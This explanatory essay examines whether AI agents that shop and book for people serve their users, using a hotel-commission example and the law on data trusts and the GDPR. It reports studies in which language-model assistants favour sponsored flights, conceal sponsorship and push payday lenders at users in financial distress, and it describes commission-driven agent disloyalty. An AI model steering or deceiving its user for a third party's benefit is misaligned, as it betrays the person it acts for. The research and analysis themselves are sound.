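Suppose the booking service offers three hotels in Lisbon, the Alfama, the Bica and the Chiado. After subtracting the room price, a stay is worth 100 euros to the traveller at the Alfama, 80 at the Bica and 60 at the Chiado. The Alfama pays the service a commission of 2 euros, the Bica 10 and the Chiado 12. Whoever chooses the hotel scores each one and books the one with the highest score.

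| Who chooses | Alfama | Bica | Chiado | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service alone | 2 | 10 | 12 | Chiado |
| A loyal agent | 100 | 80 | 60 | Alfama |
| An agent that receives half the commission | 11 | 13 | 12 | Bica |
| A loyal agent, when the service withholds the Alfama | – | 80 | 60 | Bica |
| A loyal agent whose user model undervalues the Alfama | 70 | 80 | 60 | Bica |

The agent in the third row gives a little weight to the traveller's benefit, perhaps because unhappy customers leave. It values each euro of that benefit at 0.1 euros and adds its half of the commission. The Alfama therefore scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 2 = 11, the Bica 8 + 5 = 13 and the Chiado 6 + 6 = 12.

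The traveller ends up at the Bica in three of the five cases and loses 20 euros of value each time, but for different reasons. In one the agent is disloyal, in one the offers are incomplete, and in one the agent has wrong information. The service's aim is the same throughout. A new payment scheme would help only with the disloyal agent, and a better user model would help only with the misinformed one.

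The booking alone doesn't show which of these went wrong. The traveller can look for the Alfama on other sites to see whether the service withheld it. If the agent works from a readable user model, the traveller can open it to see why the Alfama scored 70, perhaps because of an old complaint about a noisy street. Disloyalty is harder to detect. A tester could swap the commissions of the Alfama and the Bica and run the search again. The half-commission agent would score the Alfama at 15 and the Bica at 9 and change its booking, while a loyal agent would keep the same one. But only someone who controls the commissions, or can simulate them, can run this test.

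The agent's choice also depends on the weight it gives the traveller. Above 0.2, the half-commission agent books the Alfama, and below 0.05 it books the Chiado. At 0.25 it scores the Alfama at 26 and the Bica at 25, so it books the Alfama, as a loyal agent would. But if the Bica then raises its commission from 10 to 14 euros, its score rises to 27 and the agent books it instead. Zhang and colleagues are right in the sense that an agent that takes commissions can serve its user well for years and still stop doing so when somebody offers a large enough commission.

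Withholding the Alfama raises the service's commission from 2 euros to 10. Withholding the Bica too could raise it to 12, unless the agent can check other sites. If one of them has a room worth 70 euros to the traveller, a loyal agent will prefer it to the Chiado, and the service has to offer the Bica to keep the booking. This is another reason for an agent to ask several services, as it did in the experiment with competing platforms.

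### How intermediaries make money

A flat subscription removes the commission from the agent's calculation. The scores become 10, 8 and 6, and the agent books the Alfama even with a weight of 0.1. The agent's owner still benefits from running fewer searches, because each one uses computing power and the fee stays the same, so the agent may search fewer sites than the traveller would like.

Commissions don't always distort the choice either. If every hotel paid 10 euros, the agent's half would add 5 to each score and the Alfama would win, although the agent would still have a reason to ignore hotels that pay nothing. The agent could also pass its commissions on to the traveller. Even if it passed on the full amounts, the Alfama would come first, because the hotels would be worth 102, 90 and 72 euros to the traveller.

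Zhang and colleagues suggest that platforms let agents search and book directly, and that agents in return bring them customers who know what they want. To make this worthwhile, they propose a system for attributing sales and sharing revenue. But if the agent gets a share of whatever each hotel pays, it is in the same position as the agent that booked the Bica. Two of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which makes phones and could itself supply such an agent. Zhang and colleagues do recognise the danger that whoever supplies the agent will become the next gatekeeper, so they ask that users be able to inspect the agent, overrule it and change providers without losing their personal data.

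Other intermediaries get their money elsewhere. Inrupt's Charlie would reach people through companies such as banks, which have their own products to sell. The Human Context Protocol is part of Loyal Agents, a joint project of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports. A university and a consumer organisation have less reason to favour a hotel, but somebody has to pay the running costs once millions of people use the system.

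Of the interests an intermediary might serve, those of advertisers are growing fastest. OpenAI's ChatGPT began carrying advertisements in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August and help pay for the free version. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers has since grown from 20,000 to more than 100,000. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate after Cyber Monday, a peak shopping day, at $3 billion a year. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so even the peak rate is less than $3 per user per year, which is very little compared with the price of a more expensive hotel room.

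OpenAI runs ChatGPT's advertising separately from the system that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model works out over several turns what the user wants, and an auction fills the sponsored slots. The traveller might therefore read about the Alfama in the answer and see the Chiado in a sponsored card. This is much better than selling slots in the answer itself. Still, the advertising system uses the conversation to match ads to the user, so what the traveller tells the assistant to get better advice also helps advertisers.

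Liu and colleagues doubt that assistants can separate advice from advertising as clearly as search engines did, because a paid suggestion presented as advice can seem like manipulation. They think users will accept paid content only if it is clearly labelled and never overrides limits they have set. Users would also need to see why an option qualified and whether payment moved it up the list. In the hotel example, these conditions would rule out the damp basement, which breaks the traveller's rule about asthma, but would allow the Chiado, which is the worst of the three options but meets every limit.

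### When a company asks for a favour

A company could also instruct the assistant to favour sponsors in its answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested 23 language models as assistants on a flight-booking site in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026). The site's instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one costing little more than half as much.

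Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In another test, the user asked to book a flight on a particular airline, and the models often mentioned a sponsored alternative. They made no false statements about either flight, but when they mentioned the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

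Wu and colleagues describe the models' choices as a weighted sum of the user's benefit and the company's, as in the hotel example. The formula fits the user's side better than the company's. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often the model recommended the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model apparently wasn't basing its recommendations on what the company would earn. It followed the hint unless the user seemed too poor, so a smaller commission would have made little difference to what it recommended.

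It also means that a fuller user model can cost its owner money, for example by revealing that they are well off. Across the AI models Wu and colleagues tested, users who seemed well off received the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

Users can resist this kind of steering. Maier and colleagues had ten open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) and two older OpenAI models repeat the flight test with an extra sentence from the user asking for a neutral table of all the flights, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but the sentence also told the models to choose on price. A different sentence, which asked only for the cheapest acceptable flight, reduced the open-weight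 models' rate to 2.4%.

A user-held model could add such a sentence to every request, so the traveller wouldn't have to remember to. The sentence may work less well for hotels than for flights, because a model can describe a noisy street as lively but has little room to make a price sound better.

More worryingly, when the assistants were told to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, both OpenAI models mentioned them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. The open-weight models did so in 95.8% of trials. These figures come from a keyword search that would also count warnings against the lenders. Maier and colleagues estimate that this affected less than 2% of replies, but they checked only 30, too few to rule out a somewhat higher figure. They argue that price comparison can't help in this case because someone in distress is in no position to shop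 around. An independent agent could compare loans for them, provided the lender wasn't also paying that agent.

### Who supplies the model?

An agent's builder may be loyal to the user and still depend on another company's language model. Kapoor and colleagues think closed models are too fragile a foundation for agent advocates because the supplier can change its strategy. They want open-weight models, which people can download and keep using in a form the supplier can't alter.

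An open model doesn't automatically serve its user's interests, as the ten in Maier and colleagues' study show. Its advantage is that whoever runs it also writes its instructions, so a model on the traveller's own laptop would receive none from a sponsor. But instructions don't always work as intended. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended them more than 90% of the time. Newer models may respond differently, and a builder would need to test each one.

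A supplier could also build the bias into the model. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a way to do this openly. It identifies the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that affect how readily the model recommends a particular brand, and lets advertisers bid to influence them. An advertiser pays more, or gets less influence, if the answers get worse for users. With this method, the builder of the traveller's agent could read every instruction the agent received and find no sign of the bias.

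Some bias arises without anyone paying for it. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three commercial models to recommend skincare products. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A rival could overcome this with a customer rating less than 0.1 stars higher. Such a bias would barely harm the traveller, because it only decides between nearly equal options, but it could ruin a small hotel that is as good as the famous one next door.

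### When the other side has a better agent

Even a loyal agent may face a better negotiator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of this in a marketplace the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents haggled for a week without consulting anyone, and people then exchanged the real goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

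Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus runs determined the real exchange. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

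People hardly noticed the difference between the models, even though they could compare the results of all four runs, which ordinary customers can't do. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. These results weaken the case for subscriptions, because a customer who can't tell a good agent from a poor one won't cancel the poor one.

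Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices, so a user can't easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions. Even a loyal and skilled agent can make mistakes if it knows too little about its user. One person's agent, for example, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Project Deal's participants were volunteers from one company trading with their colleagues, but stronger models also did better in simulations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which concerns deals between companies in a supply chain, GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. If this holds generally, a hotel would gain more from a better agent than a traveller would. In Project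 Deal, however, buyers and sellers benefited almost equally from a stronger model.

A cheaper agent may also be easier to steer. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that list order affected AI shoppers' choices mainly when the models reasoned less. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that reasoning helped mostly the largest models resist a preselected option. More reasoning changed which kinds of influence worked on agents but didn't make them immune. Since reasoning costs money, people who pay less for an agent may lose more to the services it deals with.

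An agent can also give away its user's position while bargaining. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer's agent a text description of its customer. A seller could infer from the conversation alone almost exactly how much the customer would pay. The agent didn't have to mention a budget, because speaking in keeping with the customer was enough to reveal it. Alavi and Nozari conclude that better instructions can't prevent this, and that a design which reveals less must also personalise less. Even if the traveller's store refused every question about the 150-euro limit, the hotel might still learn it from the way the agent talks.

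But knowing the other side's position doesn't always help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), AI sellers that knew a buyer's priorities made concessions without getting anything in return, which benefited the buyer. That may protect the traveller for now in open-ended bargaining, but not from a booking service that uses ordinary software to raise the price once it knows the traveller's limit.

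### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary duty could also bind an intermediary to its user's interests. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that the law should treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries", because people have to trust them with sensitive data, much as they trust doctors and lawyers, and can't see what happens to it. The companies' duties would be narrower than a doctor's. They could still sell advertising, but they couldn't invite people's trust and then use the data against them. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard gave the example of a map app, which shouldn't call a route the best one because a restaurant along the way has paid it to.

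Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the legal scholar David Pozen argued in a long 2019 critique that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and that a second loyalty to users would conflict with the first. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but a company that makes its money from targeted advertising has one at the centre of its business. A duty to users would achieve little unless it were strong enough to remove that conflict, and removing it would end the business. Khan and Pozen also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from breaking up dominant companies or restricting how they make money.

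Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law creates a duty to users, a company has to obey it just as it obeys rules on pollution, and lawmakers can still enforce competition law as well. This reply addresses the formal conflict between duties better than the practical one. A company that earns more by favouring the Chiado will keep looking for ways to favour it that a court won't recognise as disloyal.

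The dispute was mainly about social networks and search engines, which don't claim to act for anyone in particular. An AI agent that books a hotel does claim to act for its user, so it is more like a lawyer or an estate agent. *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, from the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank, summarises a report by Sally Hubbard, who wants the law to apply traditional fiduciary duties to AI agents that do the work of human agents. The institute would also accept a weaker rule, under which users must at least understand when an agent works for a company. Under that rule, the traveller would learn that the agent receives half the commission, but not that the Alfama was the better choice.

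A duty of loyalty would apply most clearly to that half-commission agent. An agent that undervalued the Alfama by mistake would at most have been careless. The booking service that withheld the Alfama would owe the traveller no loyalty unless the law made it a fiduciary too. A service that depends on commissions is the kind of business for which Khan and Pozen thought the duty least workable.

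## Can a trust or cooperative act for people better than each can alone?

Even with a loyal agent, the traveller has little to bargain with. If the booking service won't explain why it withheld the Alfama, the traveller can leave, but the service loses only perhaps 30 euros a year in commission. The traveller also has limited control over their own data, because other people's data can reveal much of the same information. Data trusts and data cooperatives try to solve both problems by letting many people act through one organisation.

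### What other people's data reveals

Suppose the traveller has a friend with similar tastes, and their limits on what they will pay for a room have a correlation of 0.9. The booking service would pay 10 euros to know either person's limit exactly, and proportionally less for a partial answer. The friend values keeping their own limit private at 5 euros, while the traveller values the same privacy at 20 euros.

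The friend sells their data for 6 euros. The sale also removes 0.9², or 81%, of the service's uncertainty about the traveller, measured as the average squared error of its best guess. The traveller has lost 81% of 20 euros, or 16.20 euros' worth of privacy, without agreeing to it or being paid. Keeping the rest private is worth only 3.80 euros to the traveller, who would now accept 4 euros for data they wouldn't have sold for 19.

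The friend's sale does more harm than good. The service gains information worth 10 + 8.10 = 18.10 euros, while the two people lose privacy worth 5 + 16.20 = 21.20 euros. The sale goes ahead because the friend considers only their own loss of 5 euros. Someone negotiating for both people would ask for at least 21.20 euros, and the service would refuse.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in which the correlation is close to 1. The platform buys both people's data for almost nothing, because each has little left to protect once the other sells. The paper finds that competition between platforms doesn't fix this and may make it worse. A low price for data is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

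The problem grows with the number of people. In *The Economics of Social Data*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) show that a company has to pay each person only for the harm added by their own disclosure, which shrinks as more people share. They also note that sharing can help others, as when drivers' locations reveal a traffic jam. An organisation that always refused to share would lose those benefits.

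In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) measured how much people's contacts reveal about them on Twitter. They collected the posts of 927 users and of the 15 people each user mentioned most, then estimated how often an ideal program could predict a user's next word. With posts from enough contacts, it could do so about 61% of the time. Adding the user's own posts raised this only to 64%. They conclude that a platform could keep 95% of its potential accuracy about someone who deletes their account.

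That figure is too pessimistic for much the same reason that Puda's 97.2% was too optimistic. Posts by unrelated users were enough to reach 51%, because English is repetitive and many people discuss the same news. Contacts provided about three-quarters of the possible improvement over that level. Guessing words is also different from guessing a hotel budget, but three-quarters is still a lot to learn about someone who shares nothing.

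A person's information can also reach AI services through other people's assistants. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that also take in information about other people. If the friend's assistant reads a group chat about the Lisbon trip, it can collect information about the traveller's asthma, whatever rules the traveller has set in their pod.

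### Bottom-up data trusts

In a legal trust, trustees hold something for the benefit of other people, called beneficiaries. In the 2019 article *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence propose that people use trusts to pool their legal rights over data. The most important are the rights to get a copy of the data, move it to another company and have it deleted.

Delacroix and Lawrence mention that members might keep their data in a personal data store and let the trustees exercise the rights over it. The traveller's pod could therefore still hold the budget and the health record, while trustees negotiated the terms on which booking services may read them. If a service broke those terms, the trustees could demand that it delete what it had read.

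Trustees have a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They can receive a salary, but they can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. A trustee who chose hotels for the traveller couldn't take half the commission. If beneficiaries complain to a court, the trustees must show that they acted loyally and prudently, and the court can intervene in how they run the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence insist that trustees be independent of the companies that use the data. They reject Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries because of the same conflict of interest that Khan and Pozen pointed out.

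Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts with different terms. One might open its members' data to medical research, while another might seek the best financial return or share as little as possible. People could switch trusts when their views changed. A member would leave by using the rights to move and delete data, but data about several people is hard to divide. If a family shares a smart speaker, for example, it may be unclear which recordings a departing member can take. Delacroix and Lawrence leave each trust to set its own rules for this.

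Genetic data reveals information about relatives, so they suggest a family trust for it. One person would put their genome under the trustees' control for the benefit of their children or other relatives. The trustees would have to consider people who never supplied any data, which the friend in the earlier example had no reason to do.

### Looser trusts and cooperatives

The term "data trust" often means something else. In a 2017 review of Britain's AI industry, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti used it for a repeatable set of terms and procedures that would help organisations share data with AI developers. A hospital and a software company could use one without giving patients any say. Delacroix and Lawrence doubt that such a framework has anything in common with a legal trust.

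*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes a data cooperative, which belongs to its members, from a trust, in which people hand control to a trustee with a legal duty to them. The two can overlap, since a trust's terms can require its trustees to consult the members. But the majority in a cooperative can outvote the traveller, whereas trustees are supposed to treat beneficiaries impartially.

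### What the pilots and MIDATA have done

The Open Data Institute, now the steward of Solid, tested the looser kind of trust. According to DataIQ's *ODI study reveals huge appetite for data trusts*, the institute ran three government-funded pilots from December 2018 to March 2019 to examine whether a trust could increase access to data. The pilots covered the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. The institute reported great interest from organisations around the world and concluded that trusts could help when the parties' interests conflict. However, interest from organisations that want data is little evidence that trustees would protect the people the data describes.

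The Data Trusts Initiative, which has worked with Delacroix, came closer to her and Lawrence's idea. A donation from the Patrick J McGovern Foundation paid for its research and pilots (ML@CL, *Data Trusts Initiative*). Gardner (2022) describes the first two pilots, one in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, and the other for Born in Scotland, a study of pregnancies and the babies born from them. By January 2023 there was a third, the General Practice Data Trust (University of Cambridge, *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?*, 2023).

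These projects seem to have spent much of their time working out what a data trust should be. A July 2023 publication from the Scottish project, listed in the University of Warwick's *Research Outputs*, is still about what a data trust is and what it could offer health research. There is little public evidence that any of the three pilots has negotiated with a company for its members.

MIDATA, a non-profit Swiss cooperative, has lasted longer. MIDATA's *Cooperative* says the organization was founded in 2015 and now focuses on health data and smartphone apps. People store encrypted data on its platform, choose which medical studies may use it, and can withdraw it at any time. They can open an account by joining a research project, but this doesn't make them members. MIDATA's *Frequently asked questions* explains that account holders have the same rights over their own data as members, but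 members also share control of the cooperative. Members set its policies at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests.

MIDATA doesn't pay people for their data. Its co-founder Ernst Hafen told Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that financial rewards were "exactly the wrong incentives", and the cooperative puts any profit back into its services. Its scope has narrowed since its early years, when *Ethical sharing of health data in online platforms* described a platform for all personal data, including shopping, location and finances. It has supported several research apps, but its membership numbers and running costs are harder to establish.

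*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites MIDATA as an example of a cooperative that pools data for collective negotiation. That description fits only partly, because each person decides separately whether to share with each study. MIDATA is good evidence that people can govern a data store together for more than ten years, but much weaker evidence that they can force a reluctant company to change its terms.

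### What a trust could demand from an AI service

In a *New York Times* article from February 2026, quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*, Zoë Hitzig proposes putting users' data under the control of an independent trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. Her example is MIDATA, where medical researchers can't get account holders' data without their permission. An AI company is in a stronger position because it collects its users' conversations itself, so a trust would need some way to put pressure on it other than withholding data.

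One way a trust can do better for its members than each could alone is by threatening to take them elsewhere. Suppose the booking service would lose 2 million euros a year if it stopped ranking hotels by commission, and it earns 30 euros a year from each traveller. Losing 60,000 travellers would cost it less than making the change, but losing 70,000 would cost it more. A trust with 200,000 members could therefore get the ranking changed if slightly more than a third of them were ready to leave.

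Withdrawing data is a weaker threat than withdrawing customers because a service can learn much the same things from other people's data, which is also why data is cheap. Suppose a service uses 10 million records to estimate what guests will pay on average, and a trust withdraws a random million of them. The random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so it grows by only about 5%. The service can still apply what it learned from everyone else to the people who left. Withdrawal does more damage if the members share something rare, such as an unusual disease, or if the service constantly needs new data. A language model trained on members' conversations may also keep what it learned after the company deletes the conversations.

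A trust has a clearer advantage in auditing. The traveller can't tell whether a room costs more because the service knows their budget or because it is a busy week. A trust could ask 1,000 members' agents to request similar rooms at the same time and have a random half reveal a budget of 200 euros. If other factors give prices a standard deviation of 20 euros, the difference between the two groups' average prices would have a standard error of about 1.3 euros. A gap of 5 euros would therefore be strong evidence that the service uses the budget to set prices. With only two travellers, the standard error would be about 28 euros, so a 5-euro gap could easily be due to chance.

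The same approach could help members choose an agent. Participants in Project Deal couldn't tell whether a strong or a weak model had bargained for them, but a trust that compared thousands of deals probably could.

Trustees could also demand to see what data a service holds about people. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which a substantial share of organisations failed to comply with the law when people asked for their data. Some handed over data only after a second request. Few individuals would keep asking, but a trust could employ people to do so.

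Finally, a trust could negotiate the terms of use, which the IEEE standard for privacy terms doesn't provide for. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine users telling a social network which trust they belong to, and the network applying the terms it has agreed with that trust. For an AI assistant, those terms could ban the use of its memory for advertising or require it to disclose every sponsored suggestion. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, say that groups could also bargain for regular reports and future payments. They write mainly about journalists, researchers and artists, whose work AI companies want, but also cover the records of people who use language models. Their position paper doesn't test whether AI companies would agree.

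### Can trustees hold data rights?

Lawyers disagree about whether a data trust can be a legal trust. A 2019 report commissioned by the Open Data Institute concluded that data isn't property in the sense trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, and that what a right covers doesn't have to be property. For example, money in a bank account is only a right to payment from the bank, and trustees commonly hold bank accounts.

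This is a good answer, but they acknowledge a more practical difficulty. As they read the EU's data-protection law in 2019, people could authorise a non-profit to bring complaints and court cases for them, but couldn't hand over the rights to copy, move and delete their data. Lawmakers would therefore have to change the rules before a trust could use those rights as proposed.

The rights are also limited. A company can sometimes refuse to delete data, and the right to move data covers what a person has provided, either actively or by using a service, but not everything the company has inferred.

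Competition law is another obstacle. People who agree to sell their data only on common terms can look like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to state clearly when such groups are legal, and to create exemptions if necessary.

### When members disagree

Some members will want money for their data, while others will want nobody to have it. The Data Trusts Initiative lists tension between individual and collective interests among the problems that designers of these institutions face. Delacroix and Lawrence propose letting people choose among trusts, so that those who dislike one trust's terms can join another.

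But choice among trusts weakens their bargaining power. If the 200,000 travellers split evenly among four trusts, each has 50,000 members, so none can threaten the booking service with the loss of 67,000 customers. The trusts would have to act together, which means agreeing on the terms that divided them. The service could also offer a discount to members who leave, much as a hotel could tempt its best customers away from their agents. A trust is strongest on demands that nearly all its members share, such as an honest account of who paid for a recommendation.

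People outside the trust are harder to protect. If the friend joins a trust and the traveller doesn't, the trustees owe loyalty only to the friend, and may still sell the friend's data for 6 euros. The trust's terms could forbid sales that expose other people, but a trust set up to earn money for its members has little reason to include such a rule. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest a different intermediary, which would transform each person's data to remove what it reveals about others. The service would then learn only the difference between the friend's actual limit and the limit it would predict from the traveller's. This would protect the traveller without bargaining, but the intermediary would need to know how different people's data is related, and would probably have to see a lot of data to find out.

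### Who supervises the trustees, and who pays them?

A trust is an intermediary too, so its members need a way to hold it to account. They can sue, and a case is easier to win because the trustees bear the burden of proof. But a member who has lost 20 euros on a hotel is unlikely to sue, and may never discover that a trustee was careless. Delacroix and Lawrence raise the possibility of a regulator with training requirements and a code of conduct. They also ask whether trustees should have liability insurance, since a duty to compensate members is worth little if the trustees can't pay.

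Supervision has to leave trustees able to act. UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* reports that trusts would need to balance accountability to users with effective and timely decisions. A trust with 200,000 members, for example, could not put every request from a booking service to a vote in time to reserve a hotel room.

A trust that kept a percentage of each data sale would have a conflict of interest, because it would earn more by selling more, much as an agent on commission has a reason to book the Bica. A flat membership fee would avoid this. At 5 euros a year, 200,000 members would provide a million euros for staff, lawyers and audits, but a new trust with 2,000 members would have only 10,000 euros. It would need other funding until it was large enough to achieve anything. The British pilots relied on the government and a charitable foundation, and Delacroix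 and Lawrence ask whether the public should pay for trustees as it pays for doctors.

Delacroix and Lawrence also consider assigning people who haven't chosen a trust to a publicly funded one, as some countries do with pensions. This could give a trust hundreds of thousands of members from the start. They worry that this is paternalistic, and would require an easy way out, frequent reminders of the alternatives and regular reviews of whether the trust serves its members. The reviews would matter most, because people who never chose a trust are unlikely to check what its trustees are doing.

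## What does the law require of services and intermediaries?

The law can sometimes make a booking service delete a traveller's budget that it has already read, which a Solid pod can't do. The EU's main law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. It requires the service to erase the budget if the traveller withdraws consent and the service has no other legal ground for keeping it. To use such rights, the traveller has to know who is responsible for the data, and a personal data store makes that harder to work out.

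### Who is responsible for data in a personal store?

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Both must keep the data secure, but only the controller has to assess risky uses in advance and answer people who ask to see, correct or delete their data. Companies may therefore prefer to call themselves processors. But a company that actually makes the controller's decisions is a controller, even if its contract labels it a processor.

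Janssen, Cobbe and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized data processing*, examine how these roles fit personal data stores. The roles suit a system that one organisation designs and runs, but a store involves at least three parties. The operator provides security and sets rules for apps, a service writes the app that uses the data, and the user decides whether to install it. Some operators say in their terms who they think the controller is, but Janssen and colleagues conclude that the division of responsibility is still unclear.

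Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice help. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a case about a Facebook page, the court held that an organisation that uses someone else's platform can share responsibility with the platform's owner, though not necessarily equally. In *Fashion ID* (2019), about a shop that put Facebook's "like" button on its website, the court considered each stage of the processing separately. A company is responsible only for the stages whose purposes and means it helps to decide. For the hotel in Lisbon, that suggests something like this:

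| Stage | Who decides why and how | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller writes down a budget and a note about asthma | The traveller | Nobody, because the GDPR exempts purely personal activities |
| A provider stores the notes in a pod | The traveller decides what to keep, and the provider decides how | The provider, for security at least, and for everything it does for its own purposes |
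| The booking service's program runs inside the store | The service, within the operator's limits | The service, perhaps jointly with the operator |
| The service receives the budget and ranks hotels | The service | The service |

Designs such as openPDS and Databox, which run a company's program inside the person's data store, appeal partly because the company gets an answer without having to look after the raw data. But in the Facebook case the court held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. An insurer whose app calculates a score on a box in someone's home may therefore be responsible for the calculation, even though it never sees the electricity readings.

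The exemption for personal activities also leaves a gap, because it covers the traveller but not the company that runs the pod. That company may be only a processor, with no controller above it. If the traveller's trip notes mention a friend's illness and the friend wants the notes deleted, it isn't clear who has to respond. Few personal data stores give anyone but their owner a say over what they contain.

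### Does a store correct the imbalance of power?

Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020) write in *Personal information management systems* that "decentralising processing does not necessarily imply decentralising power", and give several reasons.

The user still knows much less than the company. An app's description may list the data it reads and its purpose, but it rarely explains why the app needs that data and not something less sensitive. Once the data leaves the store, the user can usually identify only the company that received it, not the others that received it later. The user also needs some technical and legal knowledge to judge what a disclosure could lead to.

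The store's operator could supervise the apps on the user's behalf. Mydex, for example, forbids developers to pass data on unless their notice to the user allows it. But an operator will struggle to catch developers who break the rules unless it can look inside its customers' stores, and that access would be a back door to their data. The operator may also lose income if it expels a developer that pays it fees.

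Many stores also let a company run the same calculation on thousands of people's data. The traveller can study their own bookings, while the booking service can learn what travellers in general will pay. Janssen and colleagues think this could widen the gap between the traveller and the service. Their most basic objection is that a store doesn't change the business models that create the demand for data, and makes each person responsible for resisting them. Some promoters of these stores tell companies that people who feel in control will share more data.

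This argument about how markets work includes no measurements, but later evidence supports part of it. Wu and colleagues found that almost everyone sometimes shares data a task doesn't need. The argument is weaker when an agent compares services for its user, because the agent limits what a service can gain from knowing more. It's also weaker if people act together. Janssen and colleagues themselves suggest that civil society groups or fiduciaries could write sets of preferences for people to adopt.

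Stores are designed around consent, which the law often requires. Companies generally need consent to use data on a physical device in someone's home, and often need explicit consent to use health data such as the asthma note. But they can also process data without consent to meet a legal obligation, or because they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's. The booking service may keep an invoice for the tax authorities or check a payment for fraud whether or not the traveller agrees. A permission screen that shows only what the traveller has allowed will therefore leave out some uses of their data.

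### Moving data out of a service

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people one way to fill a personal data store. They can ask a company for the data they have provided, in a structured, machine-readable format, and send it wherever they like. The company must send it directly to another company if that is technically feasible. This right to portability applies only to data that the company processes automatically and on the basis of consent or a contract.

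The largest gap in the right to data portability is inferred data. Under guidance from European regulators, the data a person "provided" includes what a company observed while they used its service, such as searches, but not what it inferred from them. People also have a broader right of access under Article 15, which covers any personal data about them and so generally includes inferences, though a company can withhold some details to protect trade secrets. Janssen and colleagues note that an access request usually produces more information than a portability request, but the company doesn't have to supply it in machine-readable form.

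| What the booking service holds | Right to move it | Right to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's reviews and contact details | Yes | Yes |
| Searches, clicks and past bookings | Yes, according to the regulators | Yes |
| A guess that the traveller would pay 180 euros | No | Generally |

Fenwick and colleagues say in a footnote that even the right of access excludes observed and derived data. That reading is narrower than the wording of Article 15 and the regulators' guidance. The traveller might learn of the 180-euro guess through an access request and copy it into their own store by hand, but a company could also answer with a score that means nothing outside its own system. AI companies' tools for exporting an assistant's memory don't solve this problem either.

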